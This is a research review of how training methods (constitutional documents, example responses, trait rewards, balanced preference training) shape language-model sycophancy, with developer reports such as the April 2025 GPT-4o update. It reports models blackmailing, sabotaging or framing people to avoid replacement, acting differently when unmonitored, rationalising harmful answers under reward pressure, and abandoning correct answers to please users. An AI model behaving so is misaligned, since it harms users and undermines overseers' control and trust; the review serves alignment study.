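OpenAI's Model Spec includes a principle called "Seek the truth together", and OpenAI's summary compares the model to "a high-integrity human assistant". Under an expanded version of the Spec, described in The Decoder's *OpenAI is thinking about a "grown-up mode" and wants ChatGPT to be less sycophantic*, models should search for the truth with users and take clear stances on issues such as disinformation. In *Introducing Model Spec Evals*, Guo and Wolfe (2026) call the Spec a "north star" towards which OpenAI keeps adjusting its systems. The Spec therefore describes a target that a model may fall short of.

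### Three routes into training

Developers can put a constitution into training as documents, as example responses or as the standard for a reward. *It's Just a Small Weapon* (Khursheed, Morris and Roger, 2026) used all three methods in turn on gpt-oss-20b, an open OpenAI model with 20 billion parameters.

They first had Claude Opus 4.6 write documents describing the constitution's rules in various settings, then trained gpt-oss-20b to predict them like any other text. Developers often do this during midtraining. The documents describe how the model should behave but give it little practice in conversation. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) turned similar documents into questions and answers, and found that models recalled the constitution better after training on the documents than after training on the questions and answers.

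To generate the example responses, the researchers had gpt-oss-20b answer questions with the constitution in its prompt. They kept the answers that followed the constitution, deleted the constitution from the prompts, and fine-tuned the model on the resulting prompts and answers. This is a form of context distillation.

In the last stage, reinforcement learning, Claude Sonnet 4.6 judged each new response against the constitution and set its reward. This method depends on the judge applying the principles correctly. The reward model described in *From Constitutions to Control* gave sycophancy a positive weight even though its constitution discouraged it.

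### Constitutional midtraining under pressure

*Constitutional Midtraining* (Cho, Tice and colleagues, 2026) tested whether documents about Anthropic's constitution help a model under pressure. The experiments used Nemotron-3-Super, a base model with 120 billion parameters.

First they extracted 40 values from the constitution and converted each definition into a vector that represents its meaning. They scored each value by its average similarity to all the others:

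centrality(*v*) = average of cos(**v**, **w**) over the other values *w*

When the values were grouped into four clusters, core ethical values had the highest average centrality (0.632) and honesty the lowest (0.578). Honesty scored lowest because its definition has less in common with the rest of the text, not because it matters least.

Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote documents about each cluster, varying the type of document, the AI system and the subject. Each document included a passage of explicit reasoning about the values, and the researchers also made a version without it. The corpus of 394 million tokens includes both versions, so no single model trained on all of it.

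The four variants of the model differed in whether the documents came in order of centrality or in a uniform mix, and in whether they included the reasoning. Each variant also received an equal share of ordinary high-quality text, and a fifth model, the control, received only ordinary text. Cho and colleagues tested all five after midtraining, after SFT, and again after fine-tuning on school maths problems, which did not reinforce the models' values.

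The table shows where the four constitutional models, taken together, did better than the control.

| Test | After midtraining | After SFT | After maths fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions about the trained values | Better | Better | Better |
| Unfamiliar AI safety questions | Better | Better | Better |
| Blackmail | 18.5 points less | 18.7 points less | 17.5 points less |
| Two turns of pressure | Better | No lasting advantage | No lasting advantage |
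| Conflicts between values | Better | No lasting advantage | No lasting advantage |
| Behaving the same when unmonitored | Better | No lasting advantage | No lasting advantage |

The documents lastingly changed the models' default behaviour, but their benefit under pressure disappeared after SFT. Cho and colleagues suggest that default behaviour depends on what the model has learned about its values, while resisting pressure is harder. The blackmail result doesn't fully fit this explanation, because that test also sets a model's values against a strong incentive. Cho regards the contrast as unexplained.

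These advantages are relative to the control, so SFT could have removed one by making the constitutional models worse under pressure or by making the control better. The two-turn test measures whether a model stays aligned with its values, which is only indirect evidence of whether it would stand by a correct fact when a user disputes it.

Neither the order of the documents nor the reasoning made a lasting difference. Right after midtraining, the models trained with reasoning chose honesty more often when it conflicted with another ethical value. But they also favoured compliant options that were ethically worse, so the reasoning did not simply make them more independent of the user.

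Cho and colleagues acknowledge several limitations. They used one constitution and far less post-training than the largest open recipes. They applied no preference training, which in Olmo 3 more than doubled capitulation to bare objections, so even the effects that lasted in their experiments might not survive a full recipe. They also had no SFT baseline with matched content. A model that learned the same material from example responses might have done equally well, which would mean midtraining has no special role.

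The control was trained on no extra text about AI behaviour, so some of the benefit may come from making that subject prominent, whatever the documents recommend. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (2026) supports this possibility. On conversational tests, models trained on documents about well-behaved AI systems and models trained on documents about badly behaved ones both did at least as well as a model trained on neither.

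### The case for teaching principles

Example responses rarely determine what a model should learn from them. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) midtrained two copies of the Llama 3.1 8B base model on documents about different principles, one favouring affordable things and the other favouring American things. They then fine-tuned both copies on the same conversations, in which an assistant preferred cream cheese to Brie. The first copy went on to prefer affordable art and transport, while the second took more pro-American political positions. Because the fine-tuning data were identical, the documents must have caused the difference.

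Examples of an assistant keeping a correct answer are similarly ambiguous, because they fit both a principle of following the evidence and a habit of never backing down. Documents explaining the principle might lead the model to learn it rather than the habit, though Li and colleagues did not try this.

The main test measured agentic misalignment. A model working as a company's email agent discovers that it may be replaced and could prevent this by doing harm. The table gives the average rate of harmful behaviour.

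| Training | Qwen2.5-32B | Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|
| Before these interventions | 68% | 54% |
| Example responses with reasoning | 48% | 14% |
| Documents, then example responses | 5% | 7% |

With much more fine-tuning data, example responses with reasoning matched the documents on Qwen3-32B, so part of the documents' benefit was reducing the fine-tuning data needed. The documents also worked better when they explained the rules. Models trained on rules without explanations sometimes reinterpreted a rule to justify a harmful action. In Qwen2.5-32B, explaining the values behind the rules reduced this from 20% to 2%, while adding subrules reduced it only to 12%. None of these tests involved a user disputing a fact.

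Kutasov and colleagues reached similar conclusions with Claude models at Anthropic. Training on documents about the constitution and stories about admirable AI characters reduced the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%, although the stories were not about blackmail. The improvement from such documents persisted through reinforcement learning.

They also compared ways of writing example responses. Claude Sonnet 4 behaved badly in 22% of tests involving blackmail, sabotage or framing someone for a crime. Training on about 10,000 examples of good behaviour in similar situations reduced this only to 15%. When the responses also discussed the ethical reasons for the choice, the rate fell to about 3%. A much smaller dataset, in which the assistant advised users on their own ethical dilemmas, worked equally well. The most important step in making it was having Claude rewrite each response to fit the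 constitution better. Without that step, the rate of bad behaviour was 19%.

This is good evidence that principles can carry over to situations that were not in the training data. It is weaker evidence about sycophancy, because a polite assistant could reliably refuse to blackmail someone and still agree with them when they are wrong.

### Starting at the beginning of pretraining

*Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues, 2026) introduced principles much earlier in training, by adding short first-person comments to about 10% of pretraining documents. In each comment, an imagined assistant reflects on the preceding text in light of a constitution. Some models were trained on these comments throughout pretraining and others only in midtraining, but both groups were trained on the same text.

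Early exposure helped more on moral dilemmas in which one option was risky. Its advantage over midtraining grew from about 4 percentage points in a model with 1.7 billion parameters to 19 points in a model with 3 billion parameters and five times as much training text. The models with early exposure ranked truthfulness and justice highest among 16 values, while the others ranked learning and creativity highest.

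The dilemmas measure which of two actions a model prefers, for example whether to report fabricated results in a drug trial, but not whether it would keep saying that the results were fabricated if a user insisted otherwise. The closest test of social pressure was a set of jailbreaks, prompts designed to get a harmful answer, some of which used persuasion. Comments in midtraining worked at least as well against these jailbreaks as comments from the start. *Alignment Pretraining* likewise found that documents in the last 10% of base-model training gave most of the benefit.

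All of Minder and colleagues' gains depended on later fine-tuning. The gains were smaller when the example responses did not express the same character as the comments. Such a mismatch could also explain why the advantage that Cho and colleagues' models had under pressure disappeared during SFT, but neither experiment tests that explanation.

### Rewarding written traits

Only one of these experiments has a reported improvement on a sycophancy test, and it used a reward. For *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models* (2026), Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues at OpenAI wrote short descriptions of 15 traits. These included truthfulness, defined as staying with the strongest claim the evidence supports, and handling conflict without capitulating or escalating. Corrigibility was also on the list and included accepting correction, so the traits included both firmness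 and openness.

A language model turned the traits into realistic conversations, each with its own grading criteria. In one, a user asks whether a medical study the assistant cited earlier is real, and a good response withdraws the claim. These conversations replaced 5% of the data in an otherwise standard reinforcement learning run. A second model received the same amount of training on standard data alone.

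The trait-trained model did better on 44 of 53 independent tests. On new conversations about truthfulness, its score rose from 0.371 to 0.542. The increase was about the same when the researchers left out conversations in which either model refused to answer, so extra refusals do not explain it.

Jagadeesh and colleagues list sycophancy among the behaviours that improved, but they measured it with Perez and colleagues' 2022 questions. The opinion questions in that set have no correct answers, so they can't test whether a model abandons one.

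A third model was trained on the same conversations but rewarded for general helpfulness, to separate the effect of the reward from that of the conversations. This model did not improve significantly on any of ten representative tests, while the model trained with the trait reward improved significantly on seven. This result is strong evidence that the written standard mattered for those seven. The ten tests did not include sycophancy, so the conversations could still account for some of the improvement in sycophancy.

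The trait-trained model was also harder to steer with a prompt to give bad medical advice. Its average health score fell by 0.119, compared with 0.251 for the standard model, yet both responded equally well to a prompt encouraging careful advice. A model needs this kind of selectivity when users push back, although the pressure here came from an instruction rather than a user's false claim.

### Knowing a rule and keeping it

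A model can learn its principles thoroughly and still break them. In *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026) invented a charter for deciding which crew gets each trading voyage. They midtrained GLM-4.5-Air, a 110-billion-parameter model, on 190 million tokens about the charter, then fine-tuned it on 8,192 assignments in which following the charter and saving money led to the same choice. When the two later conflicted, the model followed the charter 90% of the time.

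The researchers repeated the fine-tuning after replacing 164 of the examples (2%) with ones that favoured saving money over the charter. The model now followed the charter only 13% of the time. In conversation, it still answered questions about the rules correctly and expressed a preference for them over profit about as often as before. Asking a model whether it values honesty would therefore be a poor test of whether it will keep a correct answer.

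Rules also had less effect without examples. Baines and colleagues left two of the charter's seven clauses out of the fine-tuning. Midtraining on documents about the charter raised the rate at which GLM-4.5-Air followed those two clauses from 19% to 53%, but the gain was smaller when the documents described the clauses without showing anyone applying them. Most conditions had only one training run, and none involved a user making a false claim.

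In ordinary post-training, the conflicting examples could be responses that apologise and give in. Developers may not be able to find and remove them all. Blank and colleagues could not identify which preference pairs made Olmo 3 give in, even though the dataset as a whole clearly had that effect.

Reinforcement learning can have a similar effect. OpenAI midtrained a model about the size of its o4-mini on 340 million tokens of stories and articles about AI behaviour, then used reinforcement learning to train it on mathematics, coding and reasoning. The documents still influenced its answers to multiple-choice questions close to their content, including some about sycophancy, but their influence mostly disappeared in realistic conversations and agent tasks.

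Khursheed and colleagues trained models on constitutions that all told them to avoid harm and be honest, then rewarded the models for answering harmful requests disguised as maths problems. The first stage used the documents and example responses, and in some runs the constitution-based reward as well. Halfway through the second stage, the models gave harmful answers to 60% of such requests, compared with 82% for the original gpt-oss-20b under the same rewards. By the end, the rates were about equal.

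The models retained their constitution, but 92% of their harmful answers came after reasoning that the rules did not apply, for instance because a homemade blade was "just a small weapon". The same was true of only 34% of the original model's harmful answers. Giving a reason for each rule made little difference, contrary to Li and colleagues' result. But Khursheed and colleagues trained only one model per constitution, and they gave an unusual reason, America's interests.

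This seems to conflict with Kutasov and colleagues' finding that constitutional training survives reinforcement learning. Khursheed and colleagues point out that the later rewards in such studies did not favour the opposite behaviour. Later rewards that do are a serious concern for sycophancy, because the reward models in earlier sections often scored agreeing with a user's mistake above correcting it.

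### Removing a single principle

Khursheed and colleagues also trained a model on a constitution without the rule against harm. It resisted the harmful rewards about as well as the models trained with the rule, so the rule did not cause their slower decline. A developer who adds a sentence about sycophancy to a constitution and then sees less sycophancy should therefore check whether the same training without that sentence has the same effect.

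They did not remove the honesty rule, so the closest measure of its effect is MASK, a test that gives models a reason to lie. Models lied less after training on the documents and example responses, but lying returned close to its original rate after reinforcement learning that judged responses against the constitution. When later training rewarded harmful answers, the original gpt-oss-20b lied more often, while the models trained on a constitution lied only slightly more.

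Kutasov and colleagues generated example responses under instructions that stated different principles, then removed the instructions and trained models on the responses. One instruction told Claude to be deeply committed to honesty, another told it to leave important decisions to humans, and a third combined several principles. The combined version worked best in tests of blackmail, sabotage and framing someone for a crime. The instruction to leave decisions to humans could plausibly make a model give in more easily to a mistaken user, and the honesty instruction could make it firmer, but these tests can't show either effect because they don't involve a disputed fact.

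## Whether resistance to false claims also blocks true ones

A model that always repeated its first answer would get a perfect score on most tests of whether a model gives in to pressure. So if training makes a model give up fewer correct answers, the model may have become better at judging objections, or it may just change its answers less often.

### Testing both directions

Researchers test whether a model that resists false claims also resists true ones by adding cases in which it should change its answer. They object to wrong answers as well as right ones, or supply real evidence against a wrong answer. In studies of false premises, they include questions whose premises are true.

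*Room to Reconsider* applies the same bare objection to right and wrong answers. Let *a* be the share of questions the model first gets right, *k* the share of right answers it abandons, and *c* the share of wrong answers it corrects. Then

change in accuracy = (1 − *a*) · *c* − *a* · *k*

and an objection raises accuracy when *a* is below *c*/(*c* + *k*).

A test that counts only abandoned right answers can favour a setting that makes a model less accurate. Qwen3-4B first answered about 66% of the test questions correctly. When its reply to an objection was limited to 96 tokens, it abandoned 8.4% of its right answers and corrected 12.3% of its wrong ones, so accuracy fell by 1.3 points. With a limit of 1,024 tokens, it abandoned 13.6% of its right answers but corrected 43.2% of its wrong ones, so accuracy rose by 5.7 points.

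### Twenty-three models and one frontier

*Conformity Mitigations in Large Language Models Lie on a Single Resistance–Receptivity Frontier* (Hussain and Nielbo, 2026) tested 23 open models with 14 to 70 billion parameters. Each model answered a question alone, then again after reading scripted responses attributed to other models, so the pressure came from supposed peers rather than a user.

One wrong peer reversed 11.2% of the correct answers on MMLU, and four peers who agreed on a wrong answer reversed 22.8%. Four peers reversed 71.0% of correct answers on SimpleQA, a test of factual recall. Some of the reversed MMLU answers were probably lucky guesses, but four peers still reversed 14.7% of the answers that one wrong peer had not changed.

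The study scores each mitigation on two measures:

- Resistance is the share of correct answers the model keeps when all the peers are wrong.
- Receptiveness is the share of wrong answers it corrects when all the peers are right.

All six mitigations are prompts, and none involves training. The table shows how each changed the two measures on MMLU, in percentage points.

| Prompt | Resistance | Receptiveness |
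|---|---|---|
| Devil's Advocate | +1.5 | −3.7 |
| Question Distillation | +5.1 | −5.8 |
| Empowered Persona | +4.5 | −9.5 |
| Reflection | +7.9 | −15.3 |
| Anchored Reconsideration | +4.9 | −10.7 |
| Reasoning first | +2.6 | +2.2 |

The first five prompts make the model answer immediately. Across these prompts and the unmodified models, receptiveness falls almost linearly as resistance rises (R² = 0.88 on MMLU), along a line Hussain and Nielbo call a frontier. Reflection lowers receptiveness by about two points for each point of resistance it adds, so it improves accuracy only if the model is right and its peers wrong about twice as often as the reverse.

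Hussain and Nielbo tried to escape this trade-off with a prompt called Anchored Reconsideration, which tells the model to decide on the merits and change its answer only for a reason it can name. The prompt failed, probably because a confident peer who is wrong looks the same to the model as one who is right. A prompt can change how much weight the model gives its peers, but it does not show which peers are right.

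Working through the problem first gives the model a basis for its answer besides the user's claim. In 20 MMLU subjects where a model can derive the answer, such as mathematics, reasoning raised resistance by 7.2 points and receptiveness by 9.6. In the 37 subjects that depend on recall, it had no clear effect on either. The researchers divided the subjects after seeing the overall pattern, but an independent rater given only their written rule sorted 56 of the 57 the same way.

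Prompts can also supply useful information. In *A misinformation playbook sharpens judgement without breeding cynicism*, Guo, Ye and colleagues (2026) briefed a model on persuasion strategies common in false claims and reminded it that using persuasion does not prove a claim false. The model became better at telling true claims from false ones without becoming more cynical about the true ones. However, its task was to judge claims, not to defend its own answer.

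### Questions with true and false premises

Wang, Shwartz and Gonen (2026), in *Don't 'Well, Actually' Me Unless You Know What You're Talking About*, found a similar trade-off in methods for catching false premises. Most of these methods use prompts, some of which tell the model to list a question's assumptions and check each one. Another method disables certain attention heads. Only one involves fine-tuning, and they tried it on a single 7-billion-parameter model.

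In almost every setting, methods that rejected more false assumptions also rejected more true ones. The main weakness was fact-checking. With web search, Gemini 3 Flash rejected 96% of the false assumptions in a set of cancer questions but accepted only 31% of the true ones.

Training a model to resist false claims can reduce its overall accuracy. Suppose 10% of users' questions have a false premise. If a new method raises accuracy on those questions from 40% to 70% but lowers accuracy on the rest from 90% to 82%, overall accuracy falls from 85% to 80.8%.

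| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Questions with a false premise (10%) | 40% | 70% |
| Other questions (90%) | 90% | 82% |
| All questions | 85% | 80.8% |

If half the questions had false premises, as in some test sets, the same method would seem to raise accuracy from 65% to 76%. It raises accuracy only when more than about 21% of questions have a false premise.

Wang and colleagues labelled 100 questions from chatbot conversations to estimate how often real questions contain false premises, and found them in about 13%. At that rate, simply answering the question scored best overall. Because the sample is small, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from 8% to 21%. The calculation also weights needless corrections and missed falsehoods equally, which may not be right for medical questions.

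Reasoning helps models handle false premises, but sometimes makes them worse at handling true ones. Sathyanathan and colleagues tested models with reasoning on and with it off (or set to a minimum), using questions built from about 13,000 claims. Reasoning raised overall accuracy by about 2 to 11 points, but models using it still failed to challenge 26 to 42% of false claims. The table shows four of the models.

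| Accuracy (%) | True claims, off | On | False claims, off | On |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 8B | 76.8 | 69.8 | 54.7 | 67.2 |
| Qwen3 32B | 80.0 | 77.3 | 59.7 | 66.3 |
| gpt-oss-20b (medium reasoning) | 64.2 | 75.1 | 45.1 | 58.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 70.4 | 82.8 | 71.6 | 73.2 |

When they reasoned before answering, the two Qwen models became more sceptical of both true and false claims, while the other two models improved on both. These comparisons do not measure the effect of training a model to reason.

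### Deference to sources and agreement with users

A developer might want a model to resist unsupported opinions from users while still accepting good evidence from documents. This would be easier if different mechanisms inside the model controlled the two behaviours.

*Authority Bias in Language Models* gives models the same wrong answer, attributed either to a "verified source" or to a user who claims expertise. Attributing the answer to a verified source reversed 45 to 88% of correct trivia answers in seven of eight models. The researchers then found internal directions associated with each kind of claim and removed them one at a time. The table shows the percentage-point change in how often models followed the wrong answer after each removal.

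| Model | Direction removed | Wrong answer from source | Wrong answer from user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | Source | −69.6 | −16.8 |
| | User | −10.8 | −41.6 |
| gpt-oss-20b | Source | −77.5 | +8.4 |
| | User | −9.4 | −16.1 |
| OLMo 3.1 32B | Source | −64.3 | −37.2 |
| | User | 0.0 | −33.8 |

Removing the user direction left most of the models' deference to sources in place, so a model that resists users could still follow a misleading document. But the two kinds of deference are not fully separate, since in OLMo 3.1 removing the source direction reduced agreement with users about as much as removing the user direction did. The experiment did not test whether the models could still learn from correct sources.

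In *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, Shapira and colleagues tested whether resisting false claims also blocks true ones. They found that the rates at which models adopt a user's answer and a reliable source's answer tend to rise and fall together. In half their cases, the model was initially wrong and the added claim was correct. Claude Opus 5 adopted the user's answer 21% of the time and a reliable source's answer 27% of the time. For Claude Sonnet 5, the rates were 78% and 98%. Prompts that warned models only about users also made them follow sources less.

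The researchers then set 1,000 weights to zero in each of two open models, using only examples of sycophancy to choose the weights. Both models yielded less to users but also accepted fewer valid corrections from reliable sources. Their general abilities barely changed. When the researchers instead chose weights using only claims from sources, about a third of the 1,000 were the same as before.

These findings are compatible if the two behaviours share some mechanisms but not all. Training a model against agreeing with users could then make it worse at using evidence without stopping it from deferring to bad sources.

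### Scoring yielding and stubbornness together

*Suppressing Pressure, Amplifying Evidence* (He, Xu and colleagues, 2026) introduces CoPE-Bench, which puts each question to a model in six versions. One is neutral. Two add a user's opinion, one right and one wrong, and two add a passage, one supporting the correct answer and one contradicting it. The last combines a wrong opinion with a contradicting passage.

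In the combined version, a user might say that Kazakhstan's capital is Almaty while an altered passage names Shymkent. A model that answers Almaty has followed the user, one that answers Shymkent has followed the passage, and one that stays with Astana is counted as stubborn by the benchmark.

The table gives results for Qwen3.5-9B. None of the methods retrains the model's weights.

| Method | Followed the user's wrong answer | Updated to the passage's answer |
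|---|---|---|
| Unmodified model | 24.5% | 50.5% |
| Filtering the input (S2A) | 9.3% | 31.3% |
| Giving context more weight (CAD) | 42.6% | 53.8% |
| Steering attention (SPAE) | 6.0% | 60.2% |

Filtering reduced both behaviours, and giving context more weight increased both. SPAE, the method He and colleagues propose, first has the model quote the parts of the prompt that contain pressure and those that contain evidence. It then reduces attention to the pressure and increases attention to the evidence. Adjusting attention to the same number of randomly chosen tokens worked much worse, so the gain depends on distinguishing pressure from evidence.

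The benchmark's definition of stubbornness is a poor fit for true beliefs, because the contradicting passages are deliberately false and a model can lose points for keeping a correct answer. A model could improve its updating score by becoming more vulnerable to the misleading notes in *Authority Bias*.

### Training a model to hold and update

*Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating* tests training data directly by using DPO to train four models with 3 to 8 billion parameters on pairs that rewarded keeping a correct answer under pressure, pairs that rewarded correcting a wrong answer after seeing evidence, or both. The table shows the percentage-point changes for Llama 3.1 8B on a fact-checking dataset.

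| Training pairs | Yielding to pressure | Updating from a reference note | Updating when the user states the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resist pressure | −32.9 | −53.7 | −48.9 |
| Update on evidence | +4.2 | −12.5 | +9.1 |
| Both | −26.4 | +0.9 | +9.7 |

Training on pairs that taught only resistance made the model much worse at using evidence, and adding pairs that taught it to use evidence prevented the damage. Even with both kinds of pairs, resistance and use of evidence failed to improve together in 7 of the 16 combinations of four models and four datasets. Qwen3 8B, which rarely yielded before training, yielded more on all four datasets after training on the resistance pairs alone. Supervised fine-tuning on the preferred responses showed the same trade-off.

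Stengel-Eskin, Hase and Bansal (2024), in *Teaching Models to Balance Resisting and Accepting Persuasion*, had earlier proposed persuasion-balanced training. Two small models debate trivia questions, with prompts that make them argue in different ways and either accept or resist persuasion. Each turn branches into several possible replies, which form a tree. Every reply receives a score:

score = 1 if its answer is correct, otherwise 0, plus the scores of all replies directly below it

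The researchers score each reply by whether it leads to correct answers later. They turn competing replies into preference pairs, balance the examples of resisting and accepting, and train with SFT followed by DPO.

Tan, Chin and colleagues (2025) used a similar balance in Holistic DPO, a training method described in *Persuasion Dynamics in LLMs*. GPT-4o-mini wrote example responses that rejected misleading arguments and accepted correct ones. The researchers tested the method with three rounds of persuasion on questions about general knowledge and safety.

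The table combines the two studies. "Kept" is the percentage of correct answers the model still gave after misleading persuasion, and "corrected" is the percentage of wrong answers it fixed after helpful persuasion.

| Model and test | Kept: before | Resist-only | Balanced | Corrected: before | Resist-only | Balanced |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, trivia | 27 | 55 | 62 | 59 | 19 | 60 |
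| Llama 3.1 70B, trivia | 55 | 51 | 80 | 62 | 14 | 69 |
| Mistral 7B, trivia | 25 | 65 | 53 | 66 | 22 | 59 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, knowledge | 3 | 93 | 26 | 99 | 14 | 89 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, safety | 6 | 99 | 86 | 72 | 1 | 70 |

Training only for resistance sharply reduced how often models accepted valid corrections in every row of the table. Balanced training largely preserved that rate, and on trivia both Llama models got better at both resisting false claims and accepting true ones. Mistral's acceptance of corrections fell by about 6 points, which is similar to the variation between training runs.

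Stengel-Eskin and colleagues could also predict with about 96% accuracy whether the balanced 8-billion-parameter Llama model would switch answers, using only the probabilities it gave its own answer and the alternative. Balanced training seems to have taught the model to compare the two answers using knowledge it already had, which the prompts on Hussain and Nielbo's frontier did not achieve.

This would also explain why balanced training did better on safety than on general knowledge. Llama's initial accuracy rose from 72% to 89% on the safety questions during training but stayed near 37% on the knowledge questions. A model that can't identify the more plausible answer has little basis for accepting some arguments and rejecting others.

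Other training methods are also designed to reward models for distinguishing true claims from false ones. *LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway* uses preference pairs in which the user is sometimes right, so a model can't succeed by always disagreeing. The split reward tested by Mohsin, Bilal and colleagues has a similar purpose. Consistency training, by contrast, reduced the influence of correct suggestions as well as incorrect ones.

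In both persuasion studies, a "correction" was a correct claim with arguments for it, but it did not necessarily include a document the model could check. A model that learns to judge such claims by plausibility may still reject a true report of something that happened after its training data ended.

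## What developers report about their own models

Only OpenAI can run ablations on the models behind ChatGPT, so evidence about how training shapes the most widely used assistants depends heavily on what their developers publish.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 24 April 2025, OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, the model most ChatGPT users had at the time. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI began withdrawing it four days later.

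OpenAI published two explanations of GPT‑4o's sycophancy. In the first, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, it said it had focused too much on short-term feedback while adjusting the model's personality. The second, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), describes the training in more detail. The blogger Willison (2025) welcomed the second in *2nd May 2025* and recalled criticising the first as "relatively thin".

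OpenAI's reinforcement learning combines rewards for correctness, helpfulness, safety, following the Model Spec and being liked by users. The April update combined changes meant to make better use of user feedback, memory and newer data. One change added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users.

OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened the influence of its main reward, which had been limiting sycophancy. The theory of reward gaps shows how this can happen even if the main reward stays the same. Suppose the main reward scores a correction 1 point above agreement, and user ratings score agreement 1 point above a correction. With β = 1, an assistant that agrees 30% of the time before training would agree 14% of the time after training on the main reward alone, but 21% of the time if user ratings made up a quarter of the total reward. The users who give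 thumbs-up or thumbs-down ratings also wrote the prompts, and Shapira and colleagues suspect that this arrangement strengthens the bias towards agreement.

Before release, the update generally did well in OpenAI's automated tests and in an A/B test, in which a small share of users tried the new version. Some expert testers said that the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI had not asked them to look for sycophancy. Its release process also had no test for sycophancy, although staff had discussed the risk and the Model Spec discouraged the behaviour. OpenAI gave more weight to the trial users' response than to the testers' concerns and released the update.

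A/B tests that measure approval are poorly suited to detecting sycophancy. If people tend to like agreement, a more sycophantic model will score higher on the test, just as it gets more reward in training.

OpenAI had recognised the problem by Sunday, 27 April. It changed the system prompt that night, which reduced much of the harm without retraining, and began restoring the earlier version of GPT-4o on Monday. Neither account gives a sycophancy score for the old or new version. The behaviour OpenAI describes is mostly flattery and emotional validation, so the case provides little evidence of how often the update made GPT-4o abandon a correct answer.

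### Comparing a model with its predecessor

Comparing two versions of GPT-4o removes many of the confounds in comparing models from different companies, because the two versions probably share a base model and most of their post-training data. Behaviour also became more balanced when OpenAI restored the old version, so a change in what users were asking is unlikely to explain the difference.

The comparison still measures only the combined effect of the update's changes. To separate the effects of feedback, memory and newer data, OpenAI would have to train a model with each of the eight possible combinations of these changes, including none of them, and test each model for sycophancy. OpenAI does test many changes individually before combining them, and these had looked beneficial. But those tests did not measure sycophancy, so OpenAI could not use them to tell which change had caused it.

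The sycophancy may not have had a single cause. User ratings might have mattered only because another change had already weakened the main reward. OpenAI calls its explanation an early assessment. It also says that memory made sycophancy worse in some cases, but that it has no evidence that memory increases sycophancy broadly.

Comparisons between generations are weaker evidence, because a new generation can bring a new base model as well as new post-training. OpenAI also notes in its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) that its figures for older models may come from later versions than the ones it first released. The baseline may therefore have changed too.

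### Scores, tests and named changes

A reader can learn about training from a developer's report only if it includes a score, a description of the test, and the training change that might explain the result. Most reports lack at least one of these.

| Model | Sycophancy score | Test | Training change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, April 2025 update | None | None before release | User ratings in the reward, plus memory and newer data |
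| GPT-5 | 5.2 and 4, against 14.5 for GPT-4o | Fixed set of prompts | Sycophancy score used as a reward |
| Claude 4.5 models | 70–85% lower than Opus 4.1 | Petri | None named with the score |
| Gemini 3 | None, only "reduced" | None named | None named |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Half the rate of Opus 4.6 | Continuing real conversations | Synthetic relationship scenarios |

OpenAI said that for GPT-5, released in August 2025, it had graded responses for sycophancy and used the grade as a reward. Wizwand's *Sycophancy Evaluation on Offline Evaluation Set*, a page that collects published results, gives the prevalence scores in the table, 5.2 for the version that answers directly and 4 for the version that reasons first. Wizwand's *Sycophancy Evaluation on Early A/B tests Online prevalence* lists early measurements of real use, in which sycophancy fell by 69% in responses to free users and 75% in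 responses to paying users.

The drop is large, and a reward that penalises sycophancy could plausibly explain it. But GPT-5 was a new model, and OpenAI has not published results for a version trained without that reward. If the tests used the same standard as the reward, part of the drop may come from the model learning what that particular grader accepts.

Anthropic's figures for the Claude 4.5 models come from Petri, its open-source tool in which one model plays the user and another grades the conversation. *R0057/2026-04-01/C018* (2026), a fact-checking note, confirms the reduction of 70 to 85% but does not link it to any particular change in training. Google disclosed less. According to *Google Gemini sycophancy performance across models* (2026), its launch post for Gemini 3 lists "shows reduced sycophancy" among other safety improvements but gives no number.

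### Training Claude on users' objections

Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) reports how often Claude was sycophantic, along with a test and a training change. Anthropic used an automatic classifier to study about 38,000 conversations in which people asked Claude what to do in their own lives. Claude was sycophantic in 9% of them, and in 25% of those about relationships, the topic on which users also objected to its answers most often.

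The rate of sycophancy was 18% when users pushed back and 9% when they did not. Part of this gap may arise because the classifier counts failing to maintain a position when challenged as one sign of sycophancy, which can only happen if the user pushes back. Users may also push back more in conversations that were already going badly.

Anthropic then wrote artificial scenarios about relationships based on the ways people push back, such as criticising Claude's first assessment or giving a lot of one-sided detail. In training, Claude gave two responses to each scenario, and another copy of Claude graded how well they followed the constitution. These grades were used as the reward.

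Anthropic tested Opus 4.7 on real conversations in which earlier Claude models had been sycophantic, which users had shared through the feedback button. The model received the first part of each conversation, with Claude's replies presented as its own, and continued from there. This makes sycophancy harder to avoid, because Claude tends to stay consistent with what it has already said. On relationship guidance, Opus 4.7 was sycophantic half as often as Opus 4.6.

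Sycophancy also fell in other kinds of personal guidance, for which Anthropic had not written scenarios. The training may have carried over to new subjects, or some other difference between the two models may have caused the improvement everywhere. Anthropic acknowledges that it would need a version of the model trained without the new data to make a causal claim.

The choice of conversations may also favour the newer model. Huang and Cai found that two assistants can give in equally often but on different questions, so a test built from the older model's failures would make the newer one look better even if the two were equally sycophantic overall. OpenAI describes a similar effect in its jailbreak tests for GPT-6 Astra, where it expected older models to do worse because the prompts had been designed to defeat them.

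Published results on false premises suggest a much smaller gain on matters of fact than on relationship questions. *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a summary of Anthropic's results for Claude Mythos Preview, gives false-premise scores of 76.0% for Opus 4.6 and 80.0% for Mythos Preview, which also received the relationship training. *Anthropic says Claude Opus 4.7 has a 92% honesty rate, less sycophancy* (2026) reports that Opus 4.7 rejected 77.2% of false premises. Between Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, sycophancy on relationship questions halved, while the false-premise score rose by 1.2 points.

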